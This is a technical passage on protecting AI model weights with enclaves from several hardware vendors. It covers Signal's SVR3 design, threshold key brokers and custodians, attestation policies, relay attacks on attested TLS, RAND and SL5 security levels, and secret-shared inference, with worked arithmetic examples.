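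**Promise round.** Once a quorum has copied an entry, the leader announces that the entry is promised. Servers that receive this announcement will not delete the entry. The leader commits the entry, and the enclave answers the user, only after a quorum has made the promise. This adds a round of messages to each request.

With the larger quorum, seven servers can continue after only ⌊(m−s)/2⌋ = 2 crashes, compared with three in standard Raft. Connell and colleagues prove that the modified protocol never replaces a committed entry as long as an attacker rolls back no more than two servers at once. They do not try to keep the service available during such an attack, since anyone with physical access could switch the servers off.

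Spreading the seven servers across different locations makes a physical attack harder for an intruder or a few corrupt employees. But a cloud operator acting as a whole could reach all seven of its own servers, and the user would then depend on the other two domains.

### The page-level assumption

An attacker could roll back the enclave's database of users' keys and guess counts as well as the log. The attacker might restore an earlier copy of the memory that holds one user's count while leaving the log alone.

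SVR3 detects this with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that reduces a large body of data to one short fingerprint, called the root. The tree covers every database row, the latest committed log entry and a counter that records how much of the log the server has applied. If an attacker restores an old row, the row no longer matches the root. Before answering a request, the enclave copies the relevant row, log entry and counter onto a single page of memory, checks that they all match the same root, and then updates the count.

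This check depends on Connell and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can replace memory with an older version only a whole page at a time, typically 4,096 bytes. If everything the enclave needs is on one page, the attacker cannot combine a new root with an old guess count.

The actual hardware gives weaker protection. SGX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and someone with access to the memory wires could replay a single block. The attacker might restore the old guess count after the enclave has checked the data but before it uses the count. According to Connell and colleagues, only Nitro enclaves on Graviton chips encrypt memory, and SVR3 did not use those at the time. They expected this encryption to behave like that of SGX and SEV-SNP, though AWS had not published its details.

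They propose to close this gap by making the check and the update run without interruption. The enclave loads the data into the processor's cache, sets a marker to zero, and runs the check and the update. If anything interrupts it, a handler changes the marker and the enclave starts again. On SGX this would use Intel's AEX-Notify feature, and on SEV-SNP a modified operating system could do the same. They had no equivalent for Nitro.

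Their software did not include this protection when they published the design. They estimated that it would add at most 36.6 milliseconds to a request, based on a 0.3-millisecond step that an attacker interrupts 122 times. The proof about Raft therefore covers rollback of whole pages, but not a more precise physical attack on the chips SVR3 used.

### Speed, cost and upgrades

Connell and colleagues measured an average of about 365 milliseconds for storing a secret and report that recovery takes almost the same time. The phone spends about 69% of this time waiting for the servers to respond and about 30% on attestation.

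They also tested each type of enclave separately, in small clusters of three servers holding data for 10 million users.

| Trust domain | Recoveries per second | Average response with 100 client threads | Data exchanged with the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX on Azure | about 1,000 | 98.3 ms | 20.7 kB |
| SEV-SNP on Google Cloud | about 3,300 | 32.3 ms | 4.4 kB (estimate) |
| Nitro on AWS | about 1,700 | 56.9 ms | 4.6 kB |

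Every recovery needs all three domains, so the slowest one limits the whole system. Signal planned for one request per second per million users, or 500 per second for 500 million. Even the SGX test cluster handled twice that rate, although production clusters have more servers to keep in agreement.

The published cost of $0.0025 per user per year comes from Signal's staging system, a smaller version for testing. It used 15 servers, cost $2,110 a month and could serve 10 million users. For the production design, with 21 enclaves and capacity for more than 500 million users, Connell and colleagues estimated $37,663 a month, or about $0.0009 per user per year. Both figures include servers, and the production estimate also includes network traffic. Neither includes the engineers who maintain software for three different kinds of enclave.

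Upgrades take much longer than recoveries. An enclave shares data only with enclaves that run identical code, which prevents an administrator from adding a malicious version to the cluster. This rule also prevents the old enclaves from copying data to new ones during a legitimate upgrade, so each user's phone has to transfer the secret instead. After an app update, the phone takes the secret from its own storage, or recovers it from the old enclaves, and stores it in the new ones. New versions of the app take about 90 days to reach all users, so Signal must run both sets of enclaves for that long.

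Signal can deploy a fix to the processor's own code faster. It can add servers with patched processors that run the same enclave software, let them copy the data, and then shut down the old servers.

The phone also refreshes keys, which is SVR3's defence against a mobile adversary. When the paper was published, users had to re-enter their PIN for each refresh. Connell and colleagues wanted to remove this step so that keys could change more often. According to Signal's code history, a developer connected an SVR3 "rotate" function to the mobile apps on 13 September 2024, which may have been part of that work.

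### What became of SVR3

Connell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users and was still deploying the full system. The initial version may have been mostly SVR2, which already used the modified Raft protocol but ran only on SGX. But Signal's *Releases* page lists support for production SVR3 enclaves in version 0.49 of libsignal, the library that Signal's apps share.

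Signal then changed the design and later withdrew it. By September 2024 it had replaced the client code for the protocol described above with code labelled "svr4". According to the release notes reproduced in the openSUSE Linux project's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal*, version 0.65.0 of the library, packaged in January 2025, removed SVR3 from the interfaces that the apps use. Version 0.67.4, packaged in April 2025, removed support completely.

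The release notes give no reason, and they don't state whether Signal ever moved its users' recovery to all three domains or when it shut down the servers. Apps built on the current library can no longer use SVR3. SVR3 is useful as evidence mainly because a team built it and measured it at realistic scale, but it did not run long enough to show how such a design holds up over years of hardware flaws and upgrades.

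SVR2 remains in use. In February 2026, openSUSE recorded an update to SVR2's production enclave and a new production enclave for SVR-B, a separate service that Signal added to its server code in July 2025 to support encrypted backups. According to Signal's release notes, restoring from SVR-B returns a token for decrypting the backup and secret data for creating the next one.

In its release notes, Signal does not identify the hardware that runs SVR-B, so it is unclear whether any Signal service still depends on more than one vendor's enclaves. SVR2, the service known to protect recovery PINs today, depends on a single vendor's enclaves, the weakness SVR3 was designed to remove.

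## Deciding when enough enclaves agree to release a key

In SVR3, each phone used a list inside the Signal app to decide whether to trust an enclave. An AI lab that splits the key to its model weights needs servers to make that decision. It can run several key brokers, each holding one share of the key in its own enclave. When a machine requests the key, every broker checks the machine's attestation evidence and decides whether to release its share. An attacker can steal the shares from the brokers or trick the brokers into releasing them.

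### From evidence to a decision

In the RATS architecture, the machine asking for the key is the attester and each broker is a relying party. The verifier, which appraises the evidence, can be part of the broker or a separate service. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to connect these three roles. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for a result. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier first and then gives the broker the signed result.

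The passport model keeps the broker simple, but a signed result can't reflect a flaw that the vendor discloses later. The background check is safer for something as valuable as model weights.

Each release follows the usual attestation exchange, from nonce to encrypted secret. The verifier checks whether the evidence is genuine and matches the lab's reference values, a list of approved measurements. The broker then determines whether software with that measurement may have this share.

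### How the vendors' evidence differs

The verifier can't apply one test to every machine, because each vendor reports different things.

| Evidence | Code it identifies | Patch level | How acceptance ends after a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | The program as loaded, and the key that signed it | Version numbers that the verifier looks up in tables signed by Intel | Intel updates the tables and lists revoked certificates |
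| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents, with separate registers for later boot stages | As for SGX | As for SGX |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial contents | Version numbers for the processor's firmware and microcode | The verifier raises the minimum version it accepts, and AMD can revoke certificates |
| AWS Nitro | The enclave image, its kernel and its application | None, because AWS patches the platform itself | AWS has to stop issuing statements for affected machines |
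| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's firmware and driver, but not the model or the program using it | Versions that the verifier compares with reference files signed by NVIDIA | NVIDIA reports revoked certificates through an online service |

AMD also ties the signature to the patch level. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, explain that the firmware derives the signing key from the platform's version and a secret in the chip. A machine therefore signs with a different key after an update.

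The same chip can also produce different evidence in different clouds. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the main TDX measurement on Azure covers a layer of Microsoft software that runs beneath the customer's operating system. The customer's measurements come from a virtual security chip that this layer manages. Google Cloud uses Intel's standard format without such a layer, so a lab needs separate reference values for each cloud even if it runs the same software on both.

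Open-source tools translate these formats into a common one. Confidential Containers, a project for running containers in enclaves, provides a key broker called Trustee. For each type of evidence, Trustee has a module that checks the vendor's signature and turns the contents into named claims. A policy compares these claims with the reference values, and a second policy controls which secrets the machine may receive.

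Veraison, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, provides the verifier but not the broker. It can grade aspects of a machine, such as its hardware and its software, as "affirming", "warning" or "contraindicated". Teedao, by Xu and colleagues, is simpler and combines the evidence with the vendor's revocation list into a single status for each node.

A common grade makes policies easier to write but can hide important differences. A Nitro enclave could receive the same good grade as a fully patched TDX machine, even though Nitro's evidence contains no patch level to check. The result should also name the vendor, because a lab that requires enclaves from two vendors to agree has to know which vendor each enclave came from.

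### Seven brokers from three vendors

Suppose the lab runs seven brokers, four in Intel TDX enclaves, two in AMD SEV-SNP enclaves and one in a Nitro enclave. It splits the key into seven shares so that any four brokers can release it. A flaw that exposes the memory of TDX enclaves could then give an attacker four shares, which are enough to rebuild the key.

The lab also can't start the model if the Intel brokers are offline, because the AMD and Nitro brokers together hold only three shares.

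A policy that requires approval from two vendors would not fix this, because an attacker who has copied four shares can combine them on any computer without going through a broker. The lab has to build the requirement into the way it splits the key.

Nested sharing does this by splitting the key first across vendors and then across machines. The lab could require parts from any two vendors, with at least two of the four Intel brokers needed to recover Intel's part and both AMD brokers needed to recover AMD's. The following example uses a secret of 7 and arithmetic modulo 17, as before.

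1. The lab draws the line 7 + 3x and takes one point for each vendor. Intel's share is 10, AMD's is 13 and Nitro's is 16.
2. It splits Intel's 10 with a second line, 10 + 5x, and the four Intel brokers receive 15, 3, 8 and 13.
3. It splits AMD's 13 with a third line, 13 + 6x, and the two AMD brokers receive 2 and 8.
4. The Nitro broker receives 16 directly.

The first two Intel shares give 2·15 − 3 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. The AMD shares give 2·2 − 8 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. Combining the two vendors' results gives the key, 2·10 − 13 = 7. An attacker with all four Intel shares learns only Intel's 10, and the key could still be any number from 0 to 16.

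The table compares this rule with three alternatives. The last column assumes that each broker is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Brokers needed | Flaw in Intel enclaves only | All Intel brokers offline | Time per year when nobody can release the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four brokers | 4 | Exposes the key | No release | 11 seconds |
| Any five brokers | 5 | Leaves the attacker one share short | No release | 18 minutes |
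| Any two vendors | 3 or 4 | Leaves the attacker one vendor short | Still works | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| All three vendors | 5 | Leaves the attacker two vendors short | No release | 11 days |

Nested sharing reduces availability when individual machines fail. The any-four rule survives the loss of any three brokers, but the two-vendor rule can fail after losing only the Nitro broker and an AMD broker. In return, the two-vendor rule survives the loss of any one vendor. Real outages often affect several machines at once, so the times are useful only for comparing the rules.

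The lab can recover most of the lost availability by buying more machines. If it adds a third AMD broker, so that any two of the three are enough, and a second Nitro broker that holds a copy of the first one's share, yearly downtime falls to about one second.

The two-vendor rule is slightly weaker than the any-four rule against an attacker who breaks into machines one at a time. The attacker needs only three brokers instead of four if they are the right ones, such as both AMD brokers and the Nitro broker. The lab also has to check what hardware its Nitro enclaves use. On AWS servers with Intel processors, like those that Signal used, a flaw in the processor cores could expose two vendors' shares at once.

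Refreshing the shares also takes more care. If the lab replaces only the four Intel brokers' shares after Intel patches a flaw, the new ones will still combine to 10, which the attacker may already know. The lab has to refresh the vendors' shares as well as those within each group.

Nested sharing protects the stored shares, but it can't stop brokers from releasing them to an impostor. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged TDX attestation reports with a small device attached to a server's memory. If all seven brokers accept requests from TDX machines, an attacker with a forged report could obtain shares from the AMD and Nitro brokers as easily as from the Intel ones.

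### Ways around the quorum

**A shared verifier.** If all seven brokers rely on one verifier, whoever controls it can approve any machine. Several companies offer attestation as a service, and some of their customers may not notice how much depends on it. Secret Network Foundation's press release *Verification by Default* (2026) announces that the foundation's virtual machines can return several appraisals under different policies. Intel's verification service signs all of them, so they don't provide an independent check on Intel. The release describes Intel as an independent third party, but Intel is independent only of the cloud provider, not of the chip.

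An outside company can help check the cloud provider. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026), the certificate company DigiCert will vouch for systems hosted in Google Cloud. The service is meant to provide "a common root of trust" across clouds, but if a lab made every broker depend on that root, it would become a new single point of failure.

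Each broker can instead run its own verifier, although seven copies of the same software share the same bugs. In August 2026, Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, disclosed a critical flaw in its verifier. Sardar and colleagues report that the verifier could accept SEV-SNP evidence even if the field that ties the evidence to the connection was empty or missing. Brokers that use verifiers from different developers would be less likely to share such a flaw.

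A policy signer who alone controls the reference values can still defeat all seven brokers, so the lab can require several people, preferably from more than one organisation, to sign each change to those values. The brokers should also log every new policy and wait before applying it, so someone has time to object.

Requiring several signatures doesn't help if every signer approves a faulty policy. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed that Contrast, its software for running containers in enclaves, had generated policies that did not detect every substituted software image.

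Brokers can't reject a vulnerable platform until someone tells them about the flaw. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software attack that let a malicious cloud host forge SEV-SNP reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about it in August 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. During those eight months, anyone else who found the flaw could have fooled a broker that followed all of AMD's published guidance.

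If the lab requires new firmware as soon as a flaw is disclosed, it locks out its own machines until the cloud provider updates them. Under the two-vendor rule, the lab can respond to an AMD flaw by shutting down its AMD brokers and rejecting requests from AMD machines while Intel and Nitro keep running. Under the any-four rule, a flaw in TDX would force the lab to choose between leaving vulnerable Intel brokers running and losing access to the model.

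Firmware updates may not help against physical attacks. The Ritual essay describes a planned Intel feature that would let a hosting company sign an endorsement stating that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor to its factory state changes its identifier and invalidates old endorsements. A broker that required a current endorsement could then reject reports forged under the old identifier.

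**Emergency overrides.** A lab may want a way to recover the key if too many brokers fail. The simplest is to keep a complete copy in a safe, but anyone who can open the safe can then bypass the brokers. A better option is to store one extra vendor-level share offline. In the example, this is the fourth point on the line 7 + 3x, which is 2. This share reveals nothing alone but can replace any missing vendor's share, so the lab could start the model with Intel's share and the one in the safe if AMD and Nitro were both down. However, an attacker who has exploited an Intel flaw would also need only the share in the safe.

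### Relay attacks on attested TLS

A broker usually sends its share over TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, which should assure the broker that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. In July 2026, news outlets reported that a relay attack could defeat this assurance. The main paper on the attack is *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026). The CVE entry, part of a public catalogue of software flaws, dates from March 2026.

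When a broker and an enclave open a TLS connection, they first exchange values and use them to derive a shared secret. The enclave's machine then identifies itself and signs the exchange with a private key. Finally, both sides derive new keys to protect the share.

Many attested TLS designs send the evidence during the handshake, which the researchers call intra-handshake attestation. The enclave can include a short value of its choice in the evidence, and the designs use different values to tie the evidence to the connection. The researchers modelled seven options in ProVerif, a tool that analyses protocols mathematically, and found relay attacks on all of them.

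The option easiest to attack relied only on the client's nonce. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, originally used it. An attacker in the middle passes the nonce to a genuine enclave and returns the enclave's evidence to the client. The evidence is fresh and correct, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer.

Other designs include the server's public key in the evidence. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) acknowledges that the attacker then also needs the matching private key. This makes the attack considerably harder than some headlines suggested, although the key could leak through a software bug or weak random numbers, or from an outside service that supplied it.

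An attacker who can read everything in an enclave could steal the shares directly. But with the relay attack, an attacker who copies the private key during one brief leak can impersonate the enclave from another machine for as long as the enclave keeps using that key.

The more serious problem for a split key is that using different vendors doesn't protect against this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, states that it affected Cocos AI on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. If all seven brokers use the same attested TLS library, an attacker could collect every share the same way.

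Encrypting each share separately with a public key from the evidence stops an attacker who only relays messages, but not one who has the private key. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the hardware's root of trust is still sound and recommends attesting first and delivering secrets afterwards. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product that the article says already works this way.

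Diversion, a related attack, sends the client to a different genuine enclave than the one it tried to reach. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces it to designs that replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The evidence identifies the software but not whose server is running it. The attacker gains most by diverting the connection to a machine they can attack physically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes to prevent diversion by having the machine also prove which organisation it belongs to.

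### How vendors and the IETF responded

The researchers first reported the flaw in October 2025. Cocos AI acknowledged it publicly in February 2026 and published an advisory in March. The advisory text in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping firmware up to date and checking more of the evidence, but no complete workaround.

Others acted after the July reports. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable sample implementation on 22 July, and the protocol proposal behind it was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July. Privasys, another developer, moved two of its software libraries to a different design in September.

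Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in September. Meta's updated specification adds the server's public key to the evidence, so an attacker would now also need the private key. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system in 2025 without finding the relay attack. Sardar notes that the review did not use formal methods, the kind of mathematical analysis ProVerif performs.

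The SEAT working group at the IETF, which maintains TLS, is developing a standard for attested connections. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* proposes attesting after the TLS connection is established. The broker asks for evidence over that connection, and the enclave includes a value tied to the connection. The broker calculates the value for its own connection and compares the two. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the broker and another to the enclave, so the values don't match.

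In November 2026 the proposal was still an individual draft, not an adopted standard. Sardar is an author of both the attack and this alternative. A competing proposal keeps attestation inside the TLS exchange and adds a second check afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the second check makes the first one unnecessary.

Attesting later also creates a risk. Paul Wouters pointed out, in the meeting minutes published as IETF's *SEAT*, that an application might start using the connection before the attestation result arrives. A broker that did so could send its share to an attacker. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this with TLSLatch, a system described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. It checks that the server's half of the TLS key exchange came from inside the enclave, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

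## Releasing the key that decrypts model weights

In the seven-broker example, a machine that passes the checks receives shares and rebuilds the brokers' key in its own memory. The lab can instead use brokers called custodians, which keep their shares and use them to help decrypt one small item, the key to a single model. The machine receives only that model's key, and the custodians' key stays split.

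### From storage to service

Threshold decryption is too slow for a whole model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated that the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes the usual solution, envelope encryption. The lab encrypts the weights with a fast conventional cipher under a random data key, then encrypts, or "wraps", that short key under a second key. A single key service holds the second key in the paper's design, whereas a split design uses a threshold key instead.

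Suppose the lab has three custodians, one each in an Intel TDX, an AMD SEV-SNP and a Nitro enclave, and any two together can unwrap a data key (t = 1, n = 3). A model then goes from storage to service as follows.

1. The lab encrypts the weights with a new data key and wraps that key with the custodians' joint public key. It puts both results in ordinary cloud storage and erases the data key.
2. A serving machine starts an enclave containing a program that can load a model but holds no secrets. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped key, and creates a temporary key pair.
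3. The enclave sends each custodian the wrapped key and attestation evidence that includes the temporary public key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, part of a reference design, calls for fresh evidence about both the CPU and the GPU.
4. Each custodian checks the evidence against its own policy, applies its share to the wrapped key and encrypts the result with the temporary public key.
5. The enclave combines two of these partial decryptions to recover the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.

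The arithmetic is that of ElGamal decryption. Ordinary numbers modulo 17 can stand in for points on the curve. The threshold key is 7, and the Intel, AMD and Nitro custodians hold 10, 13 and 16, as in the earlier example. To wrap a data key of 12, the lab picks the random number 5 and stores 5 together with 12 + 5·7 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. The Intel custodian returns 10·5 = 50, or 16, and the AMD custodian returns 13·5 = 65, or 14. The enclave computes 2·16 − 14 = 18, or 1, and subtracts this from 13 to get 12. It never sees the threshold key. (With ordinary numbers, the enclave could work out a custodian's share by division, which a real curve prevents.)

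*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that checks AI outputs by running the model again. The system's key service sends shares of a private key to an attested enclave, which rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts users' data and erases the key. An attacker who broke into the enclave while the key was in memory would get a key that decrypts everything encrypted for the application. If the enclave received partial decryptions instead, the attacker would get only one data key. The lab can limit the damage further by using a new data key for each version of a model.

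### When the weights leak

The lab may still have plaintext weights on the machines that trained the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies once the encrypted version exists or training inside an enclave from the start. If no plaintext copy remains elsewhere and an attacker can obtain the encrypted files, the weights leak if any of these things happens:

- the attacker breaks t+1 custodians
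- the attacker breaks a serving enclave
- honest custodians accept forged evidence from the serving machine's vendor and send their partial decryptions to the attacker.

An attacker can also combine the first and third routes. An attacker who breaks b custodians and gets f honest ones to accept the forgery can unwrap the data key when b + f ≥ t + 1. Because the honest custodians all check the serving machine against the same vendor's root key, a forgery that fools one will usually fool them all, and the attacker then doesn't need to break any custodian.

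The second route covers every enclave the custodians' policies accept, including ones the lab did not start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker runs an old version of the serving program with a known flaw. If the lab retired that version but left its measurement in the policies, the evidence is genuine, so the custodians respond. The attacker then uses the flaw to take the weights.

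Malicious code added while the lab builds the serving program has the same effect. Reproducible builds, which produce an identical file each time, offer some protection because each custodian's operator can compile the published source code and approve only the resulting measurement.

### A serving fleet from one vendor

Suppose all the lab's serving machines use Intel TDX, and each vendor's enclaves have a 5% chance per year of a flaw that the attacker exploits. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the vendors' flaws are independent. It also leaves out the GPU and forged evidence. The table gives the chance that the weights leak within a year.

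| Custodians | Attacker can reach the custodians and stored files | Attacker can also reach the serving machines |
|---|---|---|
| One, on Intel | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of Intel, AMD and Nitro | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| All three of Intel, AMD and Nitro | 0.01% | 5% |

Splitting the key across vendors greatly reduces the risk from the first attacker but doesn't reduce the risk from the second, who uses the Intel flaw to read the weights directly from a serving machine. The any-two rule also adds a little risk, because an attacker who can exploit flaws in both AMD and Nitro can now get the weights.

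Buying some AMD serving machines would raise the risk from the second attacker to almost 10%, because every serving machine holds all the weights and a flaw in either vendor's enclaves would be enough to expose them. The GPU also holds the weights in plaintext, so an attacker could target it instead.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which only the accelerator (the GPU or other AI chip) can decrypt the weights, so the lab doesn't have to trust the CPU's enclave. Current products don't fully allow this. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a CPU enclave.

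Evidence forged with a stolen Intel attestation key is dangerous even if the attacker can't reach the lab's serving machines. The lab can guard against this by also requiring something an Intel key can't produce, such as a signature from its own deployment system naming the machine it is about to start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every decryption. If the lab starts ten machines and a custodian's log shows eleven releases, somebody else may have the weights, though the lab would learn this from the log only after the theft. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, so that it can't release anything the rest of the time.

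### What split custody protects

Split custody works best for weights that nobody is running. The lab can store backups with any provider and send copies over any network, because nobody can decrypt the files without t+1 custodians. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* applies the same idea to distribution, using an encrypted container image that stays unreadable until it reaches an attested enclave.

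Split custody also protects against a single insider or a single cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a lab's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them in AWS's key service, and edits the policy to grant themselves access. With split custody, that account would control only the Nitro custodian, if different people administer the others. AWS itself would also control only that custodian. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes a related distinction between the authority that controls key release and the administrators who run the machines.

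A thief may also store the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Regular resharing makes it harder to collect enough custodians' shares over the years, but it doesn't help against a future quantum computer, which could calculate the threshold key from the public key without any shares.

The lab could avoid that weakness by giving the custodians Shamir shares of the data key instead of wrapping it. They would send those shares to the serving enclave over a quantum-resistant connection, so a thief would have no wrapped key to attack. The custodians would then have to store and refresh a separate set of shares for every model.

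### What a release costs

Releasing the key adds overhead each time a machine starts, not each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word). ACM Queue describes the same pattern for enclaves in general, where a program normally presents its evidence to a key service during startup.

Signal reports that storing a secret across three clouds takes about 365 milliseconds. Custodians must also check the serving machine's evidence before releasing the key, so one second is a reasonable rough estimate for the whole release. Loading one terabyte of weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 80 seconds, so the release adds about 1% to the startup time. If the machine then runs for a week, the release takes less than 0.0002% as long as the run.

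Decrypting the weights need not add much time either, because the machine can decrypt them as they arrive. *Tessera* (2026) presents hardware that does this at close to the full data rate, although it is designed for small edge devices, not data centres.

Once the weights are loaded, the custodians have nothing more to do. The serving enclave slows the model slightly, regardless of how the lab stores its keys. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) puts the added delay at just under 1% for a model with 32 billion parameters and long inputs.

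A power failure could force a thousand machines to restart together. Even the slowest of Signal's three test clusters handled about 1,000 recoveries a second, so custodians of similar capacity could probably release the key to all of the machines within seconds. If too few custodians are available, machines already running can carry on, but the lab can't start new ones.

The hardware is cheap compared with a fleet of AI servers. Signal's staging system cost about $140 per server per month, so seven custodians would cost about $1,000 a month. Most of the money would go to the engineers who maintain software for three platforms and the separate administrators who control the policies.

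A lab doesn't need custodians for a single session. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protocol for running safety tests on private models, the enclave creates a key pair and attests to it, and the developer encrypts the model directly to that enclave. This is simpler, but the developer must keep a readable copy of the weights and encrypt them again for each new enclave.

### What labs and institutes have published

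RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights. Level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers, and level 5 (SL5) should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report includes enclaves at SL4 "when available". The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly saw enclaves as an important next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for production. Vendors have since made progress, as NVIDIA's reference design shows. RAND's levels for weights remain in use, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the techniques behind AI models.

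At SL5, RAND calls for an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out any other way to retrieve the key. Keeping a spare share in a safe would seem to break that policy. Without a spare, the lab would lose its stored weights if n − t custodians failed permanently. A lab might hesitate to accept that risk because models are expensive to retrain. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

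Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, is the most detailed of these documents on key release. It considers three places for the key service:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but it exposes the key to the provider and to anyone who takes over the lab's account.
- A machine that the lab controls avoids this, but the lab has to build a secure key service and check attestation evidence correctly.
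- A key service inside the serving enclave keeps the key from ever leaving the enclave. According to the paper, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand this option.

The third option adds no new way to steal the weights, since anyone who breaks the serving enclave already has them. But a second serving machine would have to get the key from the first, which would then act as a key broker. The key could also disappear when the machines shut down, because some enclaves have no permanent storage. Custodians in their own enclaves would survive a shutdown of the serving fleet. They would also keep the threshold key inside enclaves, though the data key would still pass to the serving machine.

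The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. It requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights or the keys that protect them. The lab can enforce this through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms" or an approval procedure. A threshold key would qualify as a split-knowledge mechanism, but the requirement is meant to stop one person acting alone, not to protect against a flaw in one vendor's chip.

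Thiergart and colleagues do apply vendor diversity to network links between facilities, which must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working. The same reasoning would support using custodians from different vendors, but they don't apply it there. Their draft also forbids connections to outside networks, so a lab that followed it could use different vendors' chips in its own facilities but could not place custodians in public clouds.

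Neither Anthropic's paper nor the SL5 draft describes a weight key split across enclaves from different vendors. RAND's lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 don't include this design either. A lab could be using it without having published it.

To protect the serving machines, which split custody leaves exposed, the SL5 draft calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, for example, an attacker who had broken the serving enclave would still need about three months to copy out one terabyte.

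## Running a model on secret-shared weights

Even with split custody, each serving machine holds the whole model in readable form. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids this by giving each of several enclaves shares of every weight. The enclaves run the model together by exchanging messages, and no single enclave can read a weight, a prompt or an intermediate result. MPC is slow, and even the fastest published systems still take seconds to run models far smaller than those of the leading labs.

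### Giving each enclave some of the layers

A simpler design, plain partition, divides the model by layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next. A lab could put a third of the layers in each of three enclaves, Intel, AMD and Nitro, and send the activations from one enclave to the next.

Partition is fast because each token crosses only a few network links. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, divided Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, between a local GPU and a cloud GPU. The round trip between them took about 80 milliseconds, and the system still produced 8.7 to 9.3 tokens a second. (Cunningham's aim was to protect users' prompts, not the weights.)

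However, each enclave holds its own layers in plaintext. A flaw in Intel's enclaves would expose a third of the model, and a flaw in AMD's would expose another third. An attacker who exploited both could try to train replacements for the missing layers, which would probably cost much less than training a whole model.

Under the 5% yearly risk per vendor assumed earlier, the chance that at least a third of the model leaks is about 14%. A secret that any two of three enclaves can rebuild has only a 0.7% chance of leaking, but an attacker who succeeded would get all of it.

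### Splitting every weight in three

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, reported what they believed was the first MPC run of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. They used replicated secret sharing, in which the model's owner splits each weight w into three random-looking numbers that add up to it:

w = w₀ + w₁ + w₂ (mod 2⁶⁴)

Each enclave receives two of the three numbers. The missing number could have any value, so the two numbers in one enclave reveal nothing about the weight, but any two enclaves together have all three. In the notation used for keys, the threshold is 1 of 3. Weights are usually fractions, so before splitting them, the owner multiplies them by 2¹⁸ and rounds them to whole numbers.

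Modulo 16, for example, a weight of 5 can be split into the shares 9, 4 and 8, and an activation of 3 into 6, 11 and 2.

| Enclave | Pieces of the weight | Pieces of the activation | Local result | Mask | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9 and 4 | 6 and 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 to Nitro |
| AMD | 4 and 8 | 11 and 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 to Intel |
| Nitro | 8 and 9 | 2 and 6 | 2 | 7 | 9 to AMD |

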